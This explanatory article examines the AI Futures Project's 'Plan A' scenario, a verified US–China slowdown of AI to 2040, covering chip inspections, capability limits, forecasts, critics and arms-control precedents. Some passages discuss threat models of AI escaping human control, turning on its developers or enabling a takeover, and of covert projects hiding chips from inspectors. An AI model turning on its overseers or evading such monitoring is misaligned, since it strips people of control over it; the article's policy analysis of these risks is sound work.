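# The slowdown to 2040 in the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario

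## What Plan A is and what its dates mean

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best human experts at virtually every mental task, arrives in 2040. Without the deal, it would have arrived in 2030. In its announcement of 9 July 2026, the AI Futures Project called Plan A the least bad plan it currently knows of.

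The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop. According to Wikipedia's article on the group, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded it in Berkeley, California, in October 2024. He is its executive director and wrote Plan A with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. They drew on tabletop exercises, experience inside OpenAI, and talks with policymakers and experts at the leading AI companies. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote some of the text but is not among the six credited authors. He explains in his post *Introducing Plan A* that staying off the list lets him discuss the plan more freely. The post is therefore an unofficial account by a contributor.

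Four of the six had worked on an earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. In it, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI companies racing into an intelligence explosion, which is rapid, self-feeding progress that begins when AI does most AI research. They wrote two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", and said they were trying to predict accurately and were not recommending anything. The group now says that the scenario predicted either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

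The year in the earlier title, *AI 2027*, caused confusion. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to match humans across the board, but their medians, the years by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. So far, progress on most quantitative measures has been slower than the scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that these measures were advancing at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised the estimate to about 75% in a July update. The 2040 in the new title is the year superintelligence arrives if governments do a long list of things that the authors do not expect them to do, rather than a forecast of the same kind.

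### A recommendation with predictions inside it

Plan A describes itself as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". It recommends that governments carry out the plan and predicts what would happen if they did. The scenario's explosive economic growth and a rival's attempt to cheat, for example, are meant as rough predictions of what the policy would lead to.

This follows a method the AI Futures Project calls scenario scrutiny, which means trying to write a detailed, plausible story in which a policy succeeds. The group thinks most AI policies fail this test, because the writer has to say who does what next and finds that somebody would not do it. In *Plan A*, a post on further work published the day after the release, Larsen (2026) asked other people to write rival scenarios, some predictive and some prescriptive, and complained that competing proposals stay so abstract that their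 contradictions never surface.

According to Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, Plan A deliberately gives America extra foresight and determination and has it make only good choices. Everyone else behaves naturally, which includes trying to thwart America when that benefits them. The authors therefore assume that an American president proposes the deal, but they have to argue that China would accept it.

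Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that nobody can stress-test a policy while assuming the political transformation it depends on. This seems right about American politics, and the story is not evidence that Washington would act. It can still test whether the plan would work if Washington did act. Even a wise president could not save the plan if inspectors could not find the chips or China had no reason to sign, and most of the AI Futures Project's arguments address those two problems.

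### The path from 2028 to 2040

In the scenario, AI is plainly the main issue by the 2028 American presidential election, so candidates propose bold programmes and the winner puts one into effect in 2029, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The AI Futures Project sketches several courses the winner could take, including Plan S, a complete shutdown of frontier AI development. In the main story, the winner picks Plan A, a verified deal with China that slows AI development and then lets it continue under shared rules.

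The deal controls compute, meaning AI chips and the calculations they can perform. Each government declares its chips and moves nearly all of them into whitesites, which are licensed data centres that the other side may inspect. Undeclared chips could be used for a covert project, meaning AI development hidden from the inspectors. New training stops while the two sides set up this system and negotiate what comes next.

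Training resumes in the early 2030s. Companies must now publish their frontier research, including algorithms and training methods, under a rule called total research transparency. They must also stay within a capability limit, the highest level of AI that the deal allows at a given time. The participating states use a body called the Consortium to decide which methods and levels to permit, and they raise the limit for all parties together.

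In Plan A, AI capabilities stop rising in the mid-2030s. By then the companies have "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as the best human experts in every field but does not beat them by the wide margin that would make it superintelligence. Alexander argues for stopping there because humans can still contain such systems. Researchers spend the following years using the AIs to help with alignment, which means making an AI reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. Around 2040, once the researchers trust the result, aligned AIs receive final say over certain powers of state in a step called the handoff, and superintelligence follows soon after.

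One danger grows throughout the slowdown because factories keep making chips. Kokotajlo told the podcast 80,000 Hours, in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that if the deal broke down, the racers might have ten times as much compute as when they stopped, or even a hundred times. This stock of chips is a compute overhang, which would speed up an intelligence explosion if restrictions ended. The researcher Tom Davidson calls it "dry tinder". In response, Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction, an arrangement that lets each side destroy the other's data centres if the deal collapses.

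| Date | What happens in the scenario | Who gives the date |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | AI dominates the US presidential election | thezvi |
| 2029 | The US and China make the deal; a halt on new training follows | AI Futures Project |
| 2030 | Superintelligence would have arrived without the deal | AI Futures Project |
| Early 2030s | Training resumes under a shared, rising capability limit | Astral Codex Ten |
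| Mid-2030s | The limit stops at top-expert-dominating AI | 80,000 Hours |
| 2040 | Handoff, then superintelligence | Astral Codex Ten |

The authors state the dates 2029, 2030 and 2040 outright. For the years between, Alexander and Kokotajlo give only "early" and "mid". In his post, Alexander places the pause in the mid-2030s, then says the plan is to spend "the next ~10 years" on alignment, which would run into the mid-2040s. The scenario leaves about five years for that period, and ten years is about the length of the whole deal.

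### Fourteen, eleven and ten years

People attach different lengths of time to Plan A, and most of these are correct for some period. The scenario reaches superintelligence in 2040, fourteen years after its publication in 2026, but nothing in the plan lasts that long.

In Plan A, the agreement has to hold for about eleven years, from the deal in 2029 to superintelligence. That is the relevant period for judging whether two hostile governments could keep such an agreement going.

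The delay is ten years, from 2030 to 2040. The 2030 date is the AI Futures Project's guess about a world in which nobody signs an agreement. If that date were earlier and 2040 stayed the same, the same plan would count as a longer delay.

In Axios' *First look*, Larsen referred to yet another quantity when he described development spread over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". This claim is about how long the dangerous period lasts, and it could be true whatever year that period began.

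Only two parts of the eleven years are pauses: the halt on new training after the deal, and the hold at top-expert level from the mid-2030s to about 2040. If "early" and "mid" are read loosely, the halt lasts a year or a few and the hold lasts about five. Between the two, companies train steadily better models up to the limit.

During the hold, governments cap how capable an AI may be, but the number of AIs keeps growing. In the account on 80,000 Hours, the AI population doubles once or twice a year, and nations have to cap economic growth at one doubling per year. "Slowdown" therefore describes the whole period better than "pause", though it refers to progress towards superintelligence, not to the pace of ordinary life.

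The year 2040 is also not a deadline. If researchers have not solved alignment by then, Kokotajlo would let the pause continue indefinitely. Alexander goes further on Astral Codex Ten, saying that the intelligence explosion comes so soon after the handoff "just for narrative flow". If the trusted AIs reported that they needed until 2100 to be sure, he would give them that long.

### How the press described the pause

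The news site Semafor wrote that the group wants to temporarily pause frontier AI research so that the industry can build "some scaffolding around safe development", and that Plan A pauses development for "a couple of years".

Those words fit the beginning of the plan fairly well. During the first halt, the two governments do build something like scaffolding. They trace the chips, move them into whitesites, install monitoring equipment and work out common rules. Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare, which is close to Semafor's figure. As a description of the whole plan, though, "a couple of years" leaves out the years of permitted but limited training and the hold in the mid-2030s, which is the longer of the two pauses and the one the plan relies on for solving alignment. Scaffolding is also removed when building ends, whereas the inspections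 and limits in Plan A stay in place at least until the handoff.

"Pause of research" is also a little misleading, since much of the time is meant for research. Kokotajlo told Semafor's reporter, "We're not exactly de-growthers," and the article does note that the plan includes enough AI progress to produce unprecedented economic growth, which shorter summaries leave out.

Axios correctly reported that Plan A proposes delaying superintelligence to 2040, but summarized the prescription as "slow everything down". thezvi remarks that this summary is not technically wrong but invites an obvious misreading. Plan A projects that the economy will come close to doubling every year during the slowdown, which readers would be unlikely to guess from the summary alone.

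### What the authors now expect

The scenario's default date of 2030 was already on the late side of Kokotajlo's forecasts when the scenario was published, and the group has since moved its forecasts earlier.

Three easily confused milestones appear in these forecasts. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Full automation of AI research requires more than automating coding, since research includes deciding what to try. The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone is reached, roughly, when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team in the world working without AI.

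- **April 2026.** Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that the length of coding task an AI can complete was doubling faster than they had thought, about every four months on Kokotajlo's estimate where it had been five and a half.
- **July 2026.** In the interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded on 27 and 28 July, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028.
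- **August 2026.** Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported slightly shorter timelines and a new favourite method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up the engineers at AI companies.
- **November 2026.** Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive at some point in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. As late as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of its arriving before 2029.

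The November change came from an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI itself accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR is right, the AI-driven part of the speed-up is five months ahead of the AI 2027 story. The November figure differs from the grade of 75% because the grade averages over many predictions, while the November figure tracks only how much AI is speeding up AI research, the quantity that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

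The dates in Plan A no longer work as a schedule under the November forecast. In the scenario, the president makes the deal a year before the intelligence explosion would otherwise happen, and the AI Futures Project describes the plan as coming "only in the nick of time". Keeping that margin before a 2027 explosion would require a deal in 2026, so the 2028 election, which supplies the political push in the story, would come too late. The AI Futures Project partly anticipated this problem. It wrote in July that it wanted something like Plan A soon, because it was unsure how much time remained, and that it had picked specific years because a concrete scenario needs them. The order of events and the time each step takes can stay the same if the starting date changes, but whether any government could start that early is a separate question.

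### Ngo's complaint

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who criticised a draft of Plan A and helped improve it, objects to its mixture of aims and forecasts. In his essay *Selective Optimism*, he calls the scenario an optimistic forecast and says readers cannot tell which parts are aims and which the authors included for realism. Many other readers reported the same problem. In reply, Larsen pointed to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones.

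That answer is fair for anyone who opens the supplement, but it explains less about the story. Plan A treats carrying out the plan as a recommendation and the effects as predictions, and some events don't fit clearly into either category. Carrying out the plan requires American voters and presidents to keep choosing well for eleven years after the 2029 decision, which Plan A suggests they might do because trustworthy AI forecasters advise them. This could be read as a prediction about politics or as more of the foresight that the scenario grants America at the start. The handoff is harder to classify. Ngo would like it to go more slowly than in the scenario, and according to thezvi, so would Plan A's authors. The handoff at the headline date therefore happens at a speed that the authors neither recommend nor, given their doubts about adoption, expect.

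The policy writer Séb Krier built on Ngo's point, adding that so much detail can create a false sense of coherence, since it is not hard to design a scenario that favours a given outcome. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* grants that Plan A will obviously never happen exactly as written, and cites Eisenhower's remark that plans are worthless but planning is everything.

Ngo also advised removing the dates so that readers would look at the details and not fixate on 2040. thezvi disagrees, arguing that such a story cannot be told properly without dates and that critics would first have objected to their absence. Four months after publication, the dates no longer matched the authors' own forecasts, which supports Ngo's advice. But without dates, it would have been much harder to see that a deal in 2029 might come two years too late.

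## How long to slow down, and why not stop completely

Kokotajlo and his co-authors settled on a delay of about ten years because they see danger in both a shorter and a longer one. If AI improves too quickly, superintelligence will arrive before researchers have solved alignment. But if governments hold it back for too long, their agreement will probably collapse, and the race will start again with alignment possibly still unsolved.

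### How much time alignment needs

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also wants AI development to slow down, but he seems to think a much shorter delay would achieve a lot. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He argued that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, as Gould and Bostock (2026) note in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

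Plan A co-author Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years. Lifland thinks researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI, even if they use AI to speed up the work. But nobody can measure how far away they are, and Alexander acknowledges on Astral Codex Ten that the 2040 date for solving alignment is speculative.

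The delay is also meant to keep power from being concentrated in too few hands. The AI Futures Project argues that if one company won the race and aligned its AI, a tiny group of people, or even one person, would control the world's only superintelligences for some months. A slower pace gives dozens of companies time to catch up. An unexpected breakthrough in alignment would therefore shorten the delay the project wants, but the project would still have a reason to want one.

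### Three deadlines

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives three reasons why the governments in the scenario cannot take as long as they like. He considers the most important to be that the deal would eventually break down. According to Friedman, the authors estimate a roughly 48% chance that it collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years.

If the risk were the same every year, a 48% risk over ten years would work out at about 6.3% a year. The deal would then have a 49% chance of lasting eleven years, a 20% chance of lasting twenty-five and a 4% chance of lasting fifty. The real risk would rise and fall with elections and crises, but the calculation shows why the authors do not want to wait half a century.

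Covert projects also limit how long the slowdown can last. Plan A estimates that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of all chips. It calculates that with so little compute, a covert project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. The plan is to have finished with the deal by then.

Chips and algorithms also keep getting better, so the same AI takes less hardware to train each year. Suppose training a dangerous model takes a million chips today, and progress halves that number every year. After ten years, about a thousand chips would be enough, and after fifteen years, about thirty. Inspectors can find a data centre the size of a small city, but they could not search every university and office building for thirty chips. Alexander thinks that once the sort of hardware a university owns is enough to train a dangerous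 AI, two governments that distrust each other can no longer make a deal they can check.

This last deadline depends partly on policy. If governments could stretch the halving time in the example to two years, they would have twenty years before a thousand chips were enough. Alexander thinks some easy measures would slow the process, but that stopping it could require interventions that seem authoritarian or slow economic progress in general. He expects the problem to become pressing within a few decades.

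Alexander adds a consideration left out of the main scenario. Advanced AI might help prevent nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters, and the danger from these accumulates while people wait for it. As alignment research continues, the risk from AI falls and the other risks rise, and eventually further delay does more harm than good. He thinks this argument alone would allow a slightly longer delay than the three deadlines do, though still decades and not centuries.

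### How long arms agreements have lasted

Alexander cites two precedents as some evidence of how long such a deal might last: the START treaties, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first START treaty in July 1991. It took effect in December 1994 and expired in December 2009. New START took effect fourteen months later, in February 2011. It had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years, and the two governments used all fifteen years.

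Plan A needs a deal to last about eleven years. New START had been in effect for eleven years when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and Russia suspended its participation a year later. A Plan A deal that held for the same length of time would have lasted only just long enough.

The inspections ended before the treaty did. Both governments stopped visiting each other's bases in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never started again. A similar lapse would be a more serious problem for Plan A, because a government can put existing chips to forbidden use much faster than it can build missiles. Monitoring equipment inside the data centres could partly make up for missing inspections.

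New START expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes this largely to the war in Ukraine and to American worries that China's nuclear build-up had left the US arsenal too small. Neither was a failure to verify warhead numbers. A conflict over Taiwan could likewise end an AI deal, even if inspectors had found every chip.

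The Iran deal was much shorter-lived. Iran and six world powers reached it in July 2015 and began carrying it out in January 2016. President Trump withdrew the United States two years and four months later, in May 2018. International inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments, so better verification would not have kept the United States in the deal. A deal made in 2029 would have to survive the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036.

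The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Alexander does not discuss, has been in force since 1970. It has been under strain, and its 2026 review conference ended without agreement on a final document, according to Perry World House. One reason the treaty has lasted may be that it promises countries without nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology. Plan A makes a similar bargain by sharing AI and the wealth it produces.

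These agreements are too few and too different from one another to give a probability, but they are consistent with the authors' estimate of roughly even odds over ten years. They also suggest that how long a deal lasts depends at least as much on politics as on inspection.

### The plans that do not need a treaty

The AI Futures Project compares Plan A with four other courses the United States could take. The table shows how much time each would leave for safety work.

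| Plan | What happens | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China make a deal and slow down together | About ten years |
| B | The US sabotages rival projects | As long as the sabotage works |
| C | The leader spends its lead on safety | The length of the lead, probably months |
| D | Companies race to superintelligence | Whatever they can spare while racing |
| S | Governments shut down frontier AI development | As long as the shutdown holds |

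thezvi describes Plan D as the path the world was on before the US government reacted to Anthropic's Mythos model, and says the world is mostly still on it.

Under Plan C, or "burning the lead", the leading company would stop just short of superintelligence and work on alignment until a rival was about to overtake it. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) explains how several companies could do this together. Those that take alignment seriously would agree to pause for as long as their joint lead over the nearest company that does not. They would start the pause as late as possible so that alignment researchers could use AIs on the brink of superintelligence. Alexander uses "Plan C" more broadly, to include Plan B and some other options that remain if nobody can arrange a global pause. He calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one for that situation.

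A company can use a lead to slow down only if it has one. Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The AI Futures Project expects the winner of the race to have little lead and does not expect that company to slow down voluntarily.

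Under Plan B, the United States would try to lengthen its lead by slowing China down, while developing AI as slowly as it could without losing to China. Lifland would turn to this plan only if negotiations failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless. Iran is a discouraging precedent, because American and Israeli efforts to destroy its nuclear facilities and force it to give up its programme had not succeeded when Perry World House published its assessment in November 2026. China has a large chip industry of its own and would presumably be harder to stop.

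The choice between these plans and an international deal depends mostly on how long alignment takes. If a few extra months were enough, a careful leader could manage with Plan C, and the enormous diplomatic effort of Plan A would be unnecessary. If alignment takes many years, as the authors believe, no American company has a long enough lead. The comparison is a little uneven because the authors have worked out Plan A in far more detail than the others.

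### The case for shutting down

Plan S would also give researchers years, possibly more than Plan A would. The authors are sympathetic to it. Lifland names both plans as examples of deals the United States should seek after pausing AI research and development as soon as possible.

The AI Futures Project's choice between Plan A, a slowdown, and Plan S, a shutdown, depends on how stable the deal would be and whether more capable AI would help with safety early on. A very stable deal favours Plan S, since researchers could take their time, while a fragile one favours Plan A, because they would need to make progress before it broke down. If AIs somewhat better than today's could do much of the alignment research, a shutdown would deprive researchers of their best tool. They would lose much less if such AIs mainly made it easier to build more powerful ones.

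Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, prefers Plan S. In comments that thezvi quotes, Soares calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he doubts that people and AIs working on alignment together would reach the right answers. Trying Plan A still "doesn't look completely fatal" to him, because the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a shutdown.

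Plan A argues that a shutdown would be hard to win support for and unstable once it began. It says a lasting agreement has to keep making progress and give people some of the benefits of AI along the way. If a shutdown collapsed after twenty years, the race could resume before alignment researchers had worked with any AIs better than those that existed when the shutdown began.

The earlier calculation gives a rough idea of what Soares would have to believe to prefer Plan S. If Plan S needs twenty-five years and faces the same yearly risk of breakdown as Plan A, it has a 20% chance of lasting long enough, against 49% for Plan A. It would then be the better choice only if twenty-five years of research without stronger AI were at least two and a half times as likely to succeed as Plan A's research with it. Somebody as pessimistic about AI-assisted alignment as Soares could easily accept that.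 The assumption of equal risk is doubtful, though, because a shutdown offers voters fewer rewards but also avoids the upheaval of an economy that doubles every year.

Governments could make a shutdown more robust by also closing the most advanced chip factories and destroying the machines that print the chips. Any later race would then start with much less compute, which answers part of the authors' objection. But hidden chips would become more valuable, because a covert project would no longer face much larger open projects. A secret programme that found better algorithms during a long shutdown might come within a few years of automating AI research while everyone else made no progress.

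thezvi points to the writer Raymond Arnold, who also treats the likely length of the deal as important for choosing among versions of A and S. The governments would not have to settle this before they signed anything. Both plans begin by stopping new training, and both need inspectors who can find the chips, so negotiators could start on the shared part while they argued about whether to resume.

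### Agreeing in advance on when to slow down

All of this assumes that superintelligence may be near, which many people doubt. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom thezvi quotes, sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like himself who do not. thezvi thinks anyone who does not expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A and say so plainly.

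Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed another option, in which people who are unsure agree now on triggers for a slowdown and act only if the triggers occur. Sceptics would give up little by accepting this, since they expect the triggers not to occur for a long time, if ever.

It is hard to choose triggers that come early enough. Equipment for monitoring data centres would take a year or two to prepare, and Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to match the best human research teams in 2027. If the trigger were the full automation of AI research, governments might have only months left to build everything a verified slowdown needs. An earlier trigger would leave more time but look less alarming, and sceptics would have more reason to dispute it. Governments could partly avoid this problem by building the monitoring equipment before any trigger occurred.

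### What one company could do alone

Anthropic slowed down slightly without any agreement in late 2026, when it postponed pretraining its next frontier model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, and that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety projects. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. Its main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it.

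Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's modelling, a six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", which it is compared with a lead of a few months.

The effect is so small because Anthropic delayed a training run and did not stop its research. The group's takeoff model simulates a loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. During the six weeks, Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments and improving their algorithms with help from their existing models, and they can use what they learn when pretraining begins in January. The company mainly loses the extra help that the new model would have given if it had arrived six weeks earlier.

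A simple calculation illustrates the result, though the real model is more complicated. If the new AI model would make research 6% faster than the current one does, working without it for 42 days would mean about two and a half days of lost progress.

A delay applied to every new model has a larger effect. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version. The table gives estimates of the effects from the group's models. The superintelligence figures come from Gould and Bostock, and the others come from Lifland.

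| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Top-expert-dominating AI | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 months |
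| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Top-expert-dominating AI | About 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The waits add up because each new model reaches the researchers late, so they take longer to build the next one. The total delay is still modest because, as Gould and Bostock point out, researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. In his figures for the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Even so, none of these measures comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September, let alone Plan A's ten years.

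Häggström (2026) harshly criticizes the 14-day promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and said Amodei was offering to slow to 50. After the November essay, he thought 85 would have been more accurate.

That is a fair judgement of the delay alone. However, the modelling measures only when capabilities arrive, and Anthropic's stated aim was to make the next model safer and harder to steal. Six weeks of work by a larger safety team could be worth more than two or three extra days, depending on what the team achieves.

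Lifland is more hopeful than Amodei about capping the compute that companies use for AI research, which would slow the research that continues while training is delayed. Lifland wants an early pause in research and development partly because it would show China that the United States was serious about a deal.

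## Reaching a US–China deal and halting new training

In the scenario, the American government does little to slow AI before it makes a deal with China. Congress passes a transparency act and some other modest reforms in 2027, but Kokotajlo told the legal-affairs site Lawfare that these don't change the situation much, and the companies keep racing. According to Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, several shocks like the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos model then convince the government that it is losing control of events. Analysts keep warning that if America slows down alone, China will continue and gain a dangerous advantage, so the president proposes rules for both countries.

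The president in the scenario thinks America can't slow down alone, but doubts that China would refuse to slow down too, and finds out by asking China. Other people with the same worry about AI conclude that nothing can be done. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes the argument he often hears: America must slow down before it builds something that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does, and China won't.

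### Why the halt comes first

An unofficial *Executive summary* of the scenario puts the public declaration of chips first, then a worldwide halt on new training, then a long period of negotiation.

The halt would stop training, which produces a new model or improves an old one, but allow inference, which means running a finished model, for example to answer a customer's question. The same chips can do both, so inspectors would probably check that the declared chips were doing only inference. People could keep using the models they already had, though a business that relied on one would not get the next version.

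The governments could try to agree on a safe speed instead of a halt, but they would need rules about which kinds of training are dangerous, and in 2029 they have neither the rules nor a way to enforce them. A complete halt is easier to verify because inspectors only have to check whether a chip is training anything. It also removes a reason to stall the negotiations. The intelligence explosion is about a year away when the two sides make the deal, so a government that kept training during the talks might win the race before they ended.

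In its discussion of Plan S, the AI Futures Project argues that the best versions of a shutdown would first stop making frontier AIs more capable, because the AIs and the companies behind them gain power every day. Work on more capable AIs would resume once the world had had several years to plan.

Plan A would stop all new training runs in both countries, including the small ones that researchers use to test ideas. If the halt covered only the huge runs that produce flagship models, research would continue, as it did at Anthropic during the six-week delay. Under the full halt, researchers could still ask existing AIs to suggest improvements, but they could not lawfully try out any that required training.

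Ending the halt takes more preparation than starting it. Once training resumes, inspectors have to know what each run is doing and whether the rules allow it. Kokotajlo argues on Lawfare that nobody can enforce rules about which AIs are safe to train unless they can see the training. Before training resumes, nearly all chips must be in whitesites, factories must be sending new ones only to licensed customers, and companies must be ready to publish their research. The two governments also need a first capability limit and a way to get rid of the new chips if the deal fails.

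Plan A acknowledges that it would become riskier, slower, more frantic and more expensive if the monitoring technology arrived late. A longer halt would also test voters' patience, because they would be waiting for better AI while officials worked out how to allow it.

### An alliance without trust

On 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo compares the deal to the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. He pictures hundreds of officials on each side talking constantly and settling details as they arise, rather than two leaders simply signing a treaty. The wartime allies had been more or less enemies beforehand, and the Soviet Union spied on the American atomic bomb programme during the alliance.

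The Second World War alliance with the Soviet Union is a good precedent for cooperation between governments that distrust each other, but a less good one for a long agreement. The Soviet Union joined only after Germany invaded it, and the alliance lasted about four years, falling apart soon after the common enemy's defeat. Plan A requires eleven years of cooperation against a common enemy that many people do not believe in.

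Kokotajlo also discusses nuclear non-proliferation, another case in which a leading power restrained itself to get a deal. He thinks the leader has more reason for restraint with AI. A country's own nuclear weapons are very unlikely to go off by accident, and a president could hardly use them to become dictator. But Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AIs would more likely than not turn on their developers, and that a superintelligence would be extremely useful in a domestic power struggle.

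### What each side gains

China would sign mainly because it is losing the race. In the scenario, American companies in 2029 have better AI than Chinese ones and more chips, which will widen their lead. If the race continues, China may soon face an American superintelligence with nothing comparable of its own. For China, a tie enforced by inspectors is much better than that. Chinese companies would also learn the methods behind the best American models, which Kokotajlo calls "a serious concession". Alexander adds that the Chinese government has worries similar to America's about social disruption and AI that nobody can control.

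The deal is harder to defend for America than for China, because America is ahead and has more to give up. Kokotajlo says on 80,000 Hours that America would lose its lead in algorithms but keep its lead in compute, and in the scenario the deal locks in some of that advantage. He has no strong opinion about the exact terms, and says that anyone who finds them too generous to China can ask for something else in return.

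Kokotajlo also thinks America's lead is worth less than it looks, because America could use it fully only by racing through an intelligence explosion. America might then lose control of its own AIs. If it kept control, the president and the head of an AI company might fight over who commanded them, and the winner could become a dictator. He addresses this point to national security officials in particular, arguing that those who want America to beat China because America is a democracy should also want it to remain one. Other countries might also be so afraid of the intelligence explosion that they would start a war to prevent it. He offers these as separate reasons, so that someone who rejects two of them might still accept the third.

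Kokotajlo admits that the argument is weakest for the few people who might end up in charge, and says a president or chief executive should perhaps be "somewhat tempted" to race. This is a problem for the plan because the president has to propose the deal. Kokotajlo responds that even a president could not be sure of winning the power struggle at home, and would still have to worry about a nuclear attack or assassination.

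### How other countries join

The deal starts between the United States and China, but Kokotajlo thinks it cannot stay limited to them. Other countries host large parts of the chip supply chain, and some will have serious AI programmes of their own. The United States and China consult them from the start. Over a year or two, most major countries join, and the group becomes the Consortium. Each country regulates its own companies and can see what the others are doing, with no single global regulator.

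Alexander describes the later members as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". In exchange for following the rules, they receive data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth AI produces. He thinks this isn't strictly necessary, since no other country can do much with AI, but calls it a nice gesture for a utopian scenario.

That seems too dismissive. Alexander himself names TSMC in Taiwan as one of the few manufacturers able to make AI chips, and he addresses the problem by describing the places outside America and China with such factories as client states "on very short leashes". A government whose factories the whole deal depended on might want more than observer status.

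How much say the other countries would get is unsettled. Kokotajlo concedes that the authors "sort of handwave" over the negotiations and how much power each country ends up with. In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critic on the forum LessWrong doubts that any democracy besides the United States would have real influence, because China would object to the possibility of being outvoted. Even so, a country like India might prefer a weak vote in the Consortium to a continued race, in which it would have no vote and all the leading AI companies would be American, with a few Chinese ones behind them.

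### Whether any bargain suits both sides

Friedman argues that Plan A wins China over by offering access to algorithms, time to catch up and an eventual place near the frontier, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American advantage as containment. Yishan, a commentator quoted by thezvi, thinks China might accept equality in AI but would never sign a deal that enshrined American superiority. Prakash, whom thezvi also quotes, adds that America will insist on staying ahead.

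thezvi says that if they are right, probably no terms would be acceptable to both governments, and even a wise American president could not offer equality without getting a lot in return. thezvi still has some hope, because two countries with this much to gain from a deal often find one, and many peace treaties contained concessions that looked impossible until the day of signing.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) also thinks China will not agree to permanent second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten throttling so that China has a reason to accept a mutual deal. The threat would make refusal worse for China without requiring the United States to offer more, but it might also persuade the Chinese government that the deal was containment after all.

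Treating algorithms and compute separately gives negotiators some flexibility. Both countries would have the same methods and the same capability limit, so neither could lawfully build a smarter AI than the other, but the United States could run more copies because it has more chips. Chinese leaders could describe this as equality and American leaders as a lead, and both would be partly right. However, AIs in the scenario come to do most of the work, so the country that can run more of them will tend to grow richer.

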